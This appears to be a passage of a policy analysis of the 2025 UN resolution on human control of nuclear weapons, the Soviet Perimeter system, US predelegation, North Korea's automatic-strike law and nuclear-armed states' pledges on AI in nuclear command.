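Most of the governments that explained their votes did not dispute the principle of human control. France, Britain and the United States repeated their commitment to it in their joint statement rejecting the resolution. India told the committee that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, and China had affirmed human control in a joint statement with the United States in 2024. Russia's explanation neither endorsed nor rejected the principle. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record of the session by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, does not list Israel or North Korea among the states that explained their votes. Their votes alone don't show whether they accept the principle.

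### The missing benefits

France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, gave only one reason for their no votes in its *Explanation of vote* (2025). It said that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. India and Japan, which abstained, made similar points, according to *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), UN Transcripts' automatic transcript of the General Assembly's disarmament committee. India thought that AI could improve nuclear command and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology.

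The complaint is accurate. The preamble mentions AI's potential for verifying disarmament and reducing nuclear risk, but not for recognising a false alarm or keeping communications open during an attack. However, the omission has little practical effect because the operative paragraphs don't discourage a state from using AI for early warning as long as people remain in control.

Other governments had the same complaint and voted yes. Australia wanted more about AI's opportunities but thought the resolution sent "an important demand signal" about human control. Switzerland also wanted more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. It abstained on a preamble paragraph about AI's technical failings, partly because the wording might imply that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident, but voted for the resolution as a whole. The lack of a sentence about benefits seems a better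 reason to express a reservation, as Switzerland did, than to vote against the resolution.

The worry about benefits would be a stronger objection to a treaty. The first operative paragraph covers entire command systems, and some of their useful functions are too fast for a person to direct. For example, software that sends a launch order around damaged communication links chooses the route itself. It is unclear whether that counts as human control when a president issued the order. A government might tolerate this uncertainty in a recommendation but not in a legal obligation. France, Britain and the United States promise human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, which leaves them some room to argue that routing a message is not critical.

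### Undefined terms

Russia objected that states have no agreed definition of artificial intelligence or of human control. Without agreed definitions, its delegate argued in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), any commitment would be speculative and open to different interpretations. India was also concerned about concepts that states understand differently. Even Switzerland thought the resolution ignored what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons.

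The resolution defines neither AI nor human control. The missing definition of AI matters less than Russia suggested, because the demand for human control applies to every nuclear command system. The lack of a definition of human control is more serious. The table applies the resolution's two main phrases to arrangements that strategists have discussed or states have used.

| Arrangement | Is there "human control and oversight"? | Does the system "autonomously initiate" the decision? |
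|---|---|---|
| A president has seconds to approve an option that AI recommends | Yes, on paper | No |
| An officer orders a launch under authority delegated in advance | Yes | No |
| A machine launches unless an officer stops it | Arguable, since the officer supervises it | Probably |
| A president chooses responses in advance and switches on automatic mode | Arguable, since the president chose every response | Arguable, since defenders say the president has already decided |

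The last arrangement is Lowther and McGiffin's "dead hand", an automated launch system. A government could build one and still claim to comply with the resolution, which prohibitionists would consider a serious failure.

Better drafting could close this gap. States could agree that no system may start a nuclear launch unless a person orders that launch after the warning of an attack arrives. This rule would exclude both machines in the table without requiring a definition of AI, but it would not settle whether the president in the first arrangement is really exercising judgement. States can probably define a ban on automated launch, but would find it much harder to define meaningful human judgement. Russia's objection is therefore far stronger against a rule that requires such judgement than against one that only bans automated launch.

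Nuclear-armed states have also used undefined terms in their own pledges, as the United States and China did when they affirmed human control in 2024 without an agreed definition of it. A government may feel safer with a vague pledge than with a vague rule, because it can interpret its own pledge, while rivals can use a shared rule to accuse it of cheating. That concern is reasonable, but it is a reason to work on definitions, which the Assembly called for in the same resolution.

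### Who should discuss it

Russia also argued that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in any such discussion, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. It thought the sponsors were prejudging the outcome of international discussions on military AI that had so far produced little.

Before the vote, Mexico, the lead sponsor, told the committee that delegations had often raised the danger in disarmament meetings and that failing to address it could lead to a catastrophe. Mexico had begun consultations in July and said the resulting text belonged to the other delegations. The resolution would create no new process or mechanism and cost nothing. Egypt complained afterwards that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition to seek agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states had "still elected to turn their back".

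Russia has a point about participation, because none of the 118 states that voted for the resolution has a nuclear command system. They were asking others to accept a restraint without giving up anything themselves. Australia, which supported the resolution, encouraged Mexico to keep engaging the nuclear-weapon states because those states must manage the risk.

But the talks that Russia prefers are going badly. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the United States, France and Britain encouraged all five recognised nuclear-weapon states to join multilateral talks on strategic stability. China's director-general for disarmament, Sun Xiaobo, had already dismissed such proposals as an attempt to shift America's responsibilities onto others and said that China had "no interest in them". Russia and China blamed Washington for not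 negotiating a successor to New START, the expired treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces. Leaving nuclear-armed states to settle the matter among themselves could therefore delay agreement indefinitely.

Calling the subject premature is also a weak reason to stop discussing it, because states that lack a shared understanding of human control will have difficulty reaching one without discussion. When the Assembly voted separately on whether to return to the subject in 2026, eight states voted against and 44 abstained, according to Reaching Critical Will's record.

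### Secrecy and national policy

Russia called the subject extremely sensitive. According to Mennesson and Harjani, Pakistan complained that the sponsors had overlooked differences in how states manage their command systems and how much they disclose about them. Disclosure is a practical worry for a small nuclear force, because an enemy that learned which communication links carry the launch order, or how a system behaves when the leadership is silent, could plan a better first strike.

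The Assembly asked states to publish a policy and left each one to decide what else it could safely reveal. A government can announce that no machine will start a launch without disclosing how its command system works. Resolution 80/23 also urges states to explain how they "operationalize" human control, but it makes that explanation voluntary. Secrecy would be a much stronger objection to a rule that required inspectors to check command systems, which 80/23 does not.

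No government explicitly said that its own policy makes an international rule unnecessary. France, Britain and the United States came closest when they called their commitment to human control "long-standing" while voting against the resolution. But the General Assembly asked only for national policies, and only from "nuclear-weapon States" that "have not yet done so". The preamble acknowledges the existing affirmations by China, the United States, France and Britain. In UN usage, "nuclear-weapon States" normally means the five that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises, so if those affirmations count, the request applies mainly to Russia. It is unclear whether it also covers India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

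Three governments opposed the request even though they could say they had already met it. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that they wanted to avoid creating expectations about how nuclear-armed states should behave, which even a non-binding resolution can create. Once the Assembly has demanded human control, a government that changes its policy has to explain itself to other countries as well as to its own public.

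Governments may want to remain free to change their policy on automation if a rival automates or they come to fear an attack on their leaders. Prohibitionists want a rule to hold in exactly those circumstances. On this point, the two sides disagree less about machines than about whether a state should be able to change its mind quickly in a more dangerous world.

### Fear of UN control over AI

In its *Explanation of vote* on a companion resolution about military AI in general, the United States said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It feared that a global regime with "centralized control" over a critical technology and over American forces would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. It made this argument only about the companion resolution, though the same view may have influenced its vote on 80/23.

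The fear is about where a process might lead, because the companion resolution gave the UN no control over AI. That resolution arranged informal exchanges in Geneva, which *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes as a three-day gathering. The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, before the change of administration. Resolution 80/23 goes no further towards centralised control, because it leaves policy to each state and creates no new body.

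France and Britain do not seem to share the American fear. Neither country voted against the companion resolution or abstained on it, and it passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. They resisted only the resolution about nuclear command, which fits Mennesson and Harjani's explanation better than a general dislike of UN work on AI. The United States opposed both resolutions but said it welcomed discussion of military AI outside the UN. Its argument would therefore not rule out an agreement among the nuclear-armed states.

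### The link to disarmament

Each of the first three operative paragraphs of resolution 80/23 applies "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". France, Britain, the United States, Russia and India did not mention that phrase when explaining their votes, though every nuclear-armed state has been slow to pursue elimination. In their joint statement, the three Western governments criticised four other resolutions for referring to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright, but resolution 80/23 does not refer to the treaty.

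The phrase matters more to the resolution's supporters. Zimbabwe said it had not voted for "a license for any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons", and Iran insisted that reducing risk cannot replace disarmament. Without the phrase, the Assembly might appear to accept nuclear weapons as long as a person launches them. If sponsors removed it to win over nuclear-armed states, they could lose some of the countries that voted for the resolution.

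### The NPT conference and the nuclear ban treaty

The next attempt came at the NPT review conference in New York, which ran from late April to 22 May 2026. The NPT obliges most of its members not to acquire nuclear weapons and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to pursue disarmament. At its review conferences, members try to reach consensus on a document about how well the treaty is working and what they should do next.

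The first draft in 2026 referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons, and to measures against interference in command systems and the entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces. None of this remained in the fourth revision, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The revised draft instead favoured discussing both the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies, close to the balance that France, Britain and the United States had found missing from 80/23.

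It is not clear who had the words removed. Flatoff and Kimball, who reported from the conference, write that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to "methodically eliminate" specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their weapons. They link two late deletions, on North Korea's nuclear programme and the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, to apparent Russian objections. Neither account attributes the removal of the language on human control to Russia or any other single state.

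The conference adopted no document, mainly because of a dispute over Iran. The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the fourth revision, so an agreement would probably have gone ahead without any mention of human control. The next review conference is not due until 2031. India and Pakistan have never joined the NPT, so even a successful conference would not commit every nuclear-armed state.

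Members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons could probably agree on a ban more easily, but it would not bind the countries that have nuclear weapons. None of the treaty's 74 parties in October 2025 was nuclear-armed. France, Britain and the United States say the treaty does not change their legal obligations, and India, Pakistan and Israel have said it does not bind them. A declaration by its members can add political pressure but cannot restrict any existing command system.

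The separate UN talks on autonomous weapons cannot settle the nuclear question because they take place under a convention on conventional weapons. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the talks left open whether future measures would be legally binding.

### Promises short of a treaty

States that dislike treaties can still make a joint political promise, which is quicker to negotiate and needs no ratification. The United States tried this in 2023 with its Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI. Kimball notes that the draft included a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but the final version did not. The United States had already adopted that commitment as national policy. Since the declaration was not legally binding, the omission suggests that legal force is not the only obstacle to an international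 commitment.

At an international summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither the United States nor China endorsed the declaration.

A promise among only the nuclear-armed states could avoid most of the objections to 80/23. Each government could declare, in the same words and outside the UN, that none of its systems can start a nuclear launch unless a person orders it after the warning arrives. This would not restrict AI in early warning, require a definition of AI, give the UN any authority or force anyone to reveal how a command system works.

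The United States and China could make such a declaration first, building on their 2024 statement. The Assembly urged other states to make "similar explicit declarations". A pledge by two governments would be easier to negotiate than one by nine, but it would leave out Russia, which inherited the Soviet Perimeter system, and North Korea, whose law already provides for automatic retaliation.

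## What nuclear-armed states built, and why they kept people in charge

As far as the public record shows, no nuclear-armed state has fielded a system that could launch nuclear weapons without a person deciding to at the time. But some have come close, because they feared that an enemy would kill their leaders before anyone could order retaliation. The Soviet Union built a machine that passed the decision to officers in a bunker, and American presidents gave launch authority to generals in advance. North Korean law provides for an automatic strike, and outsiders disagree about what "automatic" means.

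### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet system Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", went on duty in 1985, according to Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*. Most public accounts describe a sequence like this:

1. A person switches the system on, presumably on the leadership's orders during a crisis.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Schwartz and Horowitz list radiation, ground shock and air pressure, and Beudot adds light.
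3. If the sensors register an explosion, the system checks whether it still has a working link to the leadership.
4. If the link is dead, the system assumes that the leaders are too and transfers launch authority to one or more officers in a protected bunker.
5. If the officers decide to retaliate, command rockets climb about thirty miles and broadcast launch codes to the surviving missiles.

A false satellite warning could not set off Perimeter, because its sensors first had to detect explosions. The check on the link to the leadership added less protection than it seems to, because a single nuclear explosion in Moscow could both trigger the sensors and cut off the leadership. This could happen even if a Soviet weapon had gone off by accident, since the sensors measured shock and radiation, which don't show whose bomb it was. The officers would then be the only safeguard. They might have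 little more information than the machine, but they could wait or try another telephone line.

Perimeter also reduced the number of people who could stop a launch. In a normal launch, missile crews have to act on the order. Perimeter's rockets would have sent the launch codes straight to the missiles, and Beudot writes that the silos would have opened even if the crews were dead. A few officers would therefore have replaced both the leaders who normally order a launch and the crews who carry it out.

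### Was it ever fully automatic?

The best-placed witness is Valery Yarynich, who served in the first Soviet ICBM division and visited Perimeter's bunkers in the early 1980s. By the account in a West Hawaii Today column about him (2012), a handful of duty officers in those bunkers might one day have had to decide for themselves whether to retaliate.

Other accounts describe a more automatic system. Smith's *The Dead Hand* (2009) says that declassified interviews with former Soviet officials raise the possibility that the system was fully automatic. The interviews also show doubts about its reliability, and some officials questioned whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a hobbyists' wiki and so a weak source, says that the original design could choose a retaliatory strike with little or no human involvement. APLN's *The Nuclear Force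 Policy Law*, a commentary by the South Korean defence researcher Lee Sangkyu, doesn't mention any officers and says that Perimeter launches its command rocket automatically.

These accounts may describe different stages of the project. Engineers could have designed an automatic system, and commanders could have added the officers before it entered service. Yarynich's version deserves the most weight because he had seen the bunkers, and a fully automatic system would have had little need for duty officers. If Soviet planners started with an automatic design, they later chose to add people, possibly in part because of the doubts about reliability.

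Yarynich also disputed that Perimeter was a doomsday machine. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a 2009 Wired article in which he and Zheleznyakov, another Soviet-era source, say its purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. Zheleznyakov said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads". Yarynich had some reason to describe such systems favorably, since he had spent his career perfecting them.

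The secrecy around Perimeter fits his account, though. Moscow did not tell Washington about it, and Bruce Blair gave the first details in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. A secret machine can reassure its owners, but it can't be the kind of commitment Schelling described, because the enemy doesn't know about it. Yarynich himself thought it "utter stupidity" to keep a deterrent secret.

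Less is known about Perimeter's current state. Lee writes about it as a working Russian system, but outsiders don't know how ready it is or whether Russia has changed the sensors or the officers' role.

### The American answer

The United States faced the same problem and relied mainly on people. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) traces how President Eisenhower's 1957 guidelines became detailed instructions in late 1959 to the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. President Kennedy left the instructions in place, although his adviser McGeorge Bundy warned that a subordinate who could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". President Johnson approved much the same instructions in March 1964.

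The commanders' freedom depended on the target. According to documents that the National Security Archive later obtained, they could use nuclear weapons against incoming bombers, or against submarines about to fire at the United States, without consulting the president. In other circumstances, they first had to make "every effort" consistent with their command's survival to reach the president. If Soviet strategic forces had attacked the United States and the president was unreachable, the head of the Strategic Air Command could order an attack on Soviet territory. A general in Europe who faced a catastrophic defeat could use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not against the Soviet Union itself unless the United States was also under attack. A conventional invasion of West Germany might have been enough to trigger a nuclear response, as Burr (2001) points out in *First Declassification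 of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*.

The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, which is still partly secret, addresses retaliation against the Soviet Union when a nuclear attack "has in fact occurred" and the commander can't contact the Joint Chiefs of Staff. These conditions closely resemble those of the Soviet system Perimeter, which also looked for a nuclear attack and a broken communications link. An American general would have checked both conditions, while in Perimeter a machine checked them and then handed the decision to officers.

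Eisenhower worried about how commanders might use this authority. Burr describes how he tightened the wording over several drafts so that nobody could assume authority "through accident or misinformation". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions and did not want them to pass the authority down without his approval. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* tells the commander to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. The possibility of recall gave the president a last chance to correct a mistake, which he would not have after launching ballistic missiles.

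Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, thought the risk was still too high. In January 1963 he told other officials that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide how to respond. But a year later he recommended that Johnson approve the updated instructions.

The most automatic American plan lasted until October 1968. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes orders for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. The orders applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country was responsible, so the United States could have destroyed China because of a Soviet accident. President Johnson changed the plan at a meeting where his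 national security adviser, Walt Rostow, called the old instructions "dangerous", according to notes published by the National Security Archive. The Joint Chiefs agreed. The new instructions allowed a limited nuclear response, and a conventional response to a conventional attack.

People, not computers, would have carried out the old plan. It was automatic because it told them exactly what to do and left them little room for judgement. A standing order can therefore be almost as rigid as a machine, though the people who receive it can still hesitate or refuse.

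The United States also tried to ensure that someone with authority would survive an attack. The National Park Service's *The Airborne Command Post System* explains that the Strategic Air Command kept a command aircraft in the air at all times so that an enemy could not silence American forces by destroying their headquarters. Other aircraft helped relay orders to submarines. According to The Black Vault's *Operation Looking Glass*, the general on board had a staff of about 20 and could order nuclear strikes if ground command centres were destroyed. Armstrong's *Looking Glass* (2016) describes a Navy aircraft with the same mission visiting a missile base to test whether it could command ICBMs.

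The Americans also had command rockets, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which HFUnderground compares to Perimeter. Such rockets only pass on an order, and Perimeter was unusual because it also had machinery that determined when the officers received the power to give one.

These measures still left the president exposed. In 1978 the Pentagon's Defense Science Board found that a president in Washington during a nuclear attack could command the forces until the attack killed him, or try to escape, but not both. The United States is not known to have responded by automating retaliation. It may have kept some predelegation instead. Blair thought President Clinton had rolled back the practice in about 1993, but in 1998 the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited sources who said some elements still existed.

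### North Korea's "automatic" strike

In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law that gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over nuclear weapons but makes an exception if an attack endangers his command system. In that case, Davenport (2022) reports in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under an "operation plan decided in advance".

The clause can be read in two ways. In *Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law* (Smith, 2022), a Reuters report, the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda interprets it as a standing order that might, for example, authorise others to launch once a senior party official confirms that Kim has been killed. He thought a technical system like Dead Hand was unlikely for now. But Lee thinks it may go too far to read the clause as delegating authority. He expects North Korea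 to try to build something like Perimeter in the long term, but says this depends on its technology and describes its early warning as weak.

Changes since 2022 favour Panda's reading. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) compares the country's 2023 constitution with the version its parliament adopted in March 2026. The new Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate authority over their use to the state's nuclear command organisation. A government that planned to let a machine retaliate would have less need for this clause. The institute calls the clause the first mention of delegation in North Korea's nuclear command. According to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), it probably puts existing plans into writing, since the 2022 law already implied something similar.

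Until recently, outsiders had to rely on a text of North Korea's constitution that the South Korean government released in May 2026. Reddy (2026), in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*, reports that North Korea published the full text in November. Cole (2026), in *North Korea drops new constitution*, also describes it as strengthening Kim's authority over nuclear forces. The "automatically and immediately" clause, which Fox News reported as an update in May, uses almost the same words as the 2022 law, so it is not evidence that North Korea has since built a new machine.

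Even as a standing order, the clause is dangerous. Perimeter required nuclear explosions, while the North Korean strike requires only that an attack put the command system "in danger". South Korea's war plans include conventional precision strikes on North Korean missile launchers and leaders. In such a war, an officer who had lost contact with Pyongyang might have to judge whether a damaged cable or a bombed headquarters put the command system in danger.

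| Arrangement | What sets it off | Who decides to launch |
|---|---|---|
| American instructions, from 1959 | Soviet strategic attack on the United States, president unreachable | The head of the Strategic Air Command |
| American plan until 1968 | Any attack on the United States, president dead or missing | Officers, under orders for a full response |
| Perimeter | Nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, no link to the leadership | Officers in a bunker, according to most accounts |
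| North Korean law, 2022 | An attack that endangers the command system | Unclear, probably officials following a plan |
| North Korean constitution, 2026 | Kim delegates his authority | The nuclear command organisation |

### Do leaders refuse to give up power?

Most of these choices came before any government publicly promised to keep humans in control, so such promises can't explain them. One explanation is that leaders don't want to surrender their most important power. Eisenhower's attention to the wording supports this, as does Article 89, which states Kim's own command authority before allowing him to delegate it. The Institute for the Study of War expects Kim to struggle to balance his desire for absolute control against the need to retaliate after a first strike.

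But Eisenhower did delegate power to commanders, and later presidents left the arrangement in place. His instructions took effect only when a commander could not reach the president or his successor, or had no time to, and they lapsed once communication was possible again. Perimeter left the decision with the leaders as long as the communication link worked. A machine that acted only after a leader's death would not reduce that leader's power either. The desire for power therefore helps to explain why leaders avoid machines that could overrule them, but not why they would refuse one that only retaliated after their deaths.

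Fear of a coup could even become a reason to automate. An autocrat who gives a general the launch codes creates a possible rival, so software that reliably followed the leader's instructions after his death might look safer than a loyal officer. The temptation would grow if a state spread its weapons among many units, because it would otherwise have to trust more officers.

### Do militaries distrust the machines?

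Unreliable technology is another reason for caution. In a fall 1979 memo published by the National Security Archive, William Odom of the White House national security staff argued against launching Minuteman missiles quickly in response to electronic warnings, because he did not think the warning systems were good enough. The former Soviet officials' doubts about Perimeter suggest that some people in Moscow also distrusted their own equipment.

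Governments that distrusted machines still sometimes took risks. President Reagan later approved criteria for nuclear planning that included launch on warning, partly to keep Moscow "uncertain" about how the United States would respond. The Soviet Union apparently put Perimeter on duty despite the doubts. McNamara also worried about a human commander, so officials who distrusted machines did not necessarily trust people.

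Progress in AI could weaken this explanation more directly than the others. If software and sensors keep improving, engineers will find it harder to argue that the technology is too unreliable. A military might also accept a less reliable machine if the alternative was an exhausted officer with a broken radio.

### Do survivable forces make automation unnecessary?

A state that can count on retaliating has less reason to automate the decision. The United States had missile submarines, airborne command posts and officers with advance authority, which together did much of what an automated system would have done.

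The Soviet Union built Perimeter even though it had missile submarines, which suggests that a command system that can survive an attack matters as much as missiles that can. Protecting missiles can also make them harder to command. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates that North Korea has 60–100 nuclear weapons and can produce material for another 7–18 a year. According to the Institute for the Study of War, North Korea is making its weapons more mobile and spreading them across different launchers. A launcher hidden in a remote valley is harder to destroy but easier to cut off from Pyongyang.

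This explanation would therefore weaken if a rival learned to find submarines or mobile launchers. It would also weaken if cyberattacks, jamming or attacks on satellites made it easier to cut communications, even if every missile remained safe. Better protected communications would strengthen it and could reduce the demand for both automation and predelegation.

### Does the owner pay for accidents?

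A state that launches by mistake is likely to be hit in return, so its leaders have a strong reason to avoid accidents. The clearest evidence is President Johnson's 1968 decision to give up a more certain and more destructive response to an attack because it could have turned another country's accident into a general war. Defense Secretary Clark Clifford justified the limited response by noting that an attack on the United States might be small or accidental.

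The same case shows how slowly this incentive can work. Bundy warned about predelegation in January 1961 and McNamara raised the danger of accidents two years later, but the plan for a full response lasted until 1968. Secrecy probably made the plan easier to leave alone, because few people outside the government knew it existed. When Johnson denied during the 1964 election campaign that commanders had advance authority, Bundy suggested making a statement, but the president never corrected the record.

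Fear of an accidental launch would also restrain a leader less if war already seemed close. A leader who expects to die in a decapitation strike within hours may care more about guaranteeing retaliation than about a small chance of launching by mistake. Effective missile defences could weaken that fear too, if they led a leader to think the country could survive the other side's response.

North Korea may be the hardest test of these explanations. Kim Jong Un fears a decapitation strike, his launchers could lose contact with him, and the country would have little to lose once an attack on Pyongyang had begun. Its weak early warning and Kim's desire for control still favour leaving the decision to people. But Kim told his party's congress in 2026 to develop AI for defence, and a system triggered only by explosions on North Korean soil would not need good early warning.

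## What the nuclear-armed states have promised and legislated

Governments kept people in charge of nuclear launches for decades before they began publicly promising to do so. In 2021 a commission advising the US government on AI recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Britain made a public commitment in June 2022. By mid-2026, according to the Arms Control Association, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had affirmed human control in some form. The wording of these commitments varies so much that some states could build an automated launch system and still argue that they had kept theirs.

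### The national positions

The table follows the association's survey, which it last reviewed in July 2026. The Russian wording comes from an unofficial machine translation.

| State | Date | Key words | What they cover | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | October 2022, repeated May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Warning, advice and carrying out the order | Policy |
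| United States | Fiscal year 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the order | Law, but only a statement of policy |
| United Kingdom | June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times | The weapons in general | Policy |
| France, with Britain and the United States | August 2022 | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions | Warning, advice and carrying out the order | Political commitment |
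| Russia | 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" | "the field of nuclear weapons" | Statement in a report |
| China, with the United States | November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision | Political commitment |
| China | November 2025 | Humans take "the ultimate responsibility" | "all relevant weapons systems" | Statement in a white paper |
| India | February 2026 | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" | The decision | Statement to a disarmament conference |
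| Pakistan | September 2024 | Same formula as France | Warning, advice and carrying out the order | Endorsed a non-binding document |
| Israel | – | None listed | – | – |
| North Korea | – | None listed | – | – |

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and a promise about how it would launch them would confirm that it does. North Korea is open about its arsenal. Its 2022 law keeps Kim Jong Un in charge in ordinary circumstances, but the clause on "automatic" strikes may leave no one in charge when a state would be most tempted to automate a launch.

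On paper, Pakistan has promised as much as France, Britain and the United States, though its best-known statement suggests less. It endorsed the Blueprint for Action from the 2024 Seoul summit, which uses the formula those three states had adopted two years earlier. The better-known statement, a reply to a UN resolution on military AI, supported "meaningful human control" of decisions to use nuclear weapons and urged all "nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it. That term normally excludes Pakistan, so the sentence reads partly as advice to others.

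### What each wording would allow

The formula about "informing and executing" is the broadest. It covers the software that reports an attack, the decision that follows, and the software that sends the order. But satellites and computers already detect launches without anyone's help, so these governments must think that some steps that inform a president are not critical. It is hard to call a filter uncritical if it discards a suspected missile track before an officer sees it, since nobody can question a decision they don't know about. The association says that states have no agreed definitions or guidelines for using AI in nuclear operations, which leaves each government to decide what is critical. The formula also requires only human "control and involvement", and an officer who glances at a ranked list of strike options and passes it on is involved.

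India's promise and the joint statement by China and the United States cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under that wording, software could determine whether an attack was real, draft the options and transmit the order, as long as a person chose to launch.

Russia's phrase, a "decisive role" for human judgement, is looser. It might cover even a version of a system like Perimeter with no officers in the bunker, because people would still decide to switch it on. Russia's report also says that the country's highest military and political leaders exercise strict oversight, and the machine translation may not convey the exact meaning of "decisive". But Russia has opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because they have no clear legal definition, and "decisive role" has none either.

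In its 2025 white paper, China calls it essential that people take ultimate responsibility and that weapons stay under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". Someone can be responsible for a machine without deciding what it does at the time. A launch would also be authorised if China's leaders had approved an automatic response in advance. The sentence does not mention nuclear weapons, so the 2024 statement remains China's clearest commitment on launch decisions.

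| Wording | Software discards a suspected missile track unseen | Software ranks strike options | A machine launches on a leader's earlier instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Informing and executing" | Forbidden if the filter is "critical" | Allowed if people take part | Forbidden |
| "The decision to use" | Allowed | Allowed | Arguable |
| "A decisive role" | Allowed | Allowed | Arguable |
| "Ultimate responsibility" | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |

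The last column is the most worrying. A government that accepted Lowther and McGiffin's defence of their "dead hand" could automate retaliation while promising human control of the decision. This would be harder under the broad formula, because starting the launch is plainly critical to executing the decision.

### The American policy and its repetition

The United States has made the most detailed commitments and passed the only law in the association's survey. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" presidential decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use.

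The Trump administration repeated the policy in May 2026, in its national report for the NPT review conference, but dropped the words "all actions critical to". Under the new wording, there is to be a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing the President's decisions". This could cover every step, however minor, or it could mean that one person somewhere in the process is enough. The drafters may only have wanted a shorter sentence, but a future administration that wanted more automation would find the 2026 version easier to reconcile with its plans.

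Both versions also cover decisions to end nuclear use. That seems sensible, since a machine that wrongly called off a retaliatory strike would undermine deterrence. But Kimball would let machines halt an escalation, which the American policy might not allow once nuclear weapons were in use.

The promise about "informing" is already somewhat harder to keep. Kimball quotes the head of Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help it analyse and interpret "vast data streams". This does not show that AI output reaches the president's nuclear briefing. If it does, the person in the loop is probably checking a summary, because nobody could read the underlying data in time.

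### The 2023 bill

An administration can replace an existing policy with a new one. In spring 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced a bill to require human control by law. Lieu said it would keep a human being in control "no matter what happens in the future", as Common Dreams (2023) reported. Buck, the only Republican sponsor of the four, accepted military uses of AI in general but called using it to launch nuclear weapons without a human chain of command "reckless".

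The bill would have barred federal spending on using an autonomous weapons system without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). It defined meaningful human control as human control of the selection and engagement of targets and of the "time, location, and manner of use".

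"Time" is the important word in that definition. A dead hand would not meet the definition, because the machine would choose when to attack, even if people had chosen the targets and method years earlier.

The ban had gaps, however. It applied only to an "autonomous weapons system", which the bill defined, following a Pentagon directive, as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. A crude device that fired every missile at fixed targets when its sensors detected an explosion might escape the ban, because it would arguably not select anything. The ban would more clearly cover Lowther and McGiffin's system, which would match an attack to one of several prepared responses. The bill also restricted only money spent to "use" such a system, so the Pentagon could still have designed, built and tested one.

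*Modernizing Arms Control* (Guerra, 2024) describes the bill as requiring human oversight of every process that informs or executes a launch. That description is closer to the Nuclear Posture Review, which the bill quoted in its findings, than to the bill's binding clause. The clause covered only launching and targeting, not early warning. Guerra wanted Congress to pass the bill partly as a signal to China, because the United States could do so without making the concessions on Taiwan that Beijing had set as a condition for nuclear talks.

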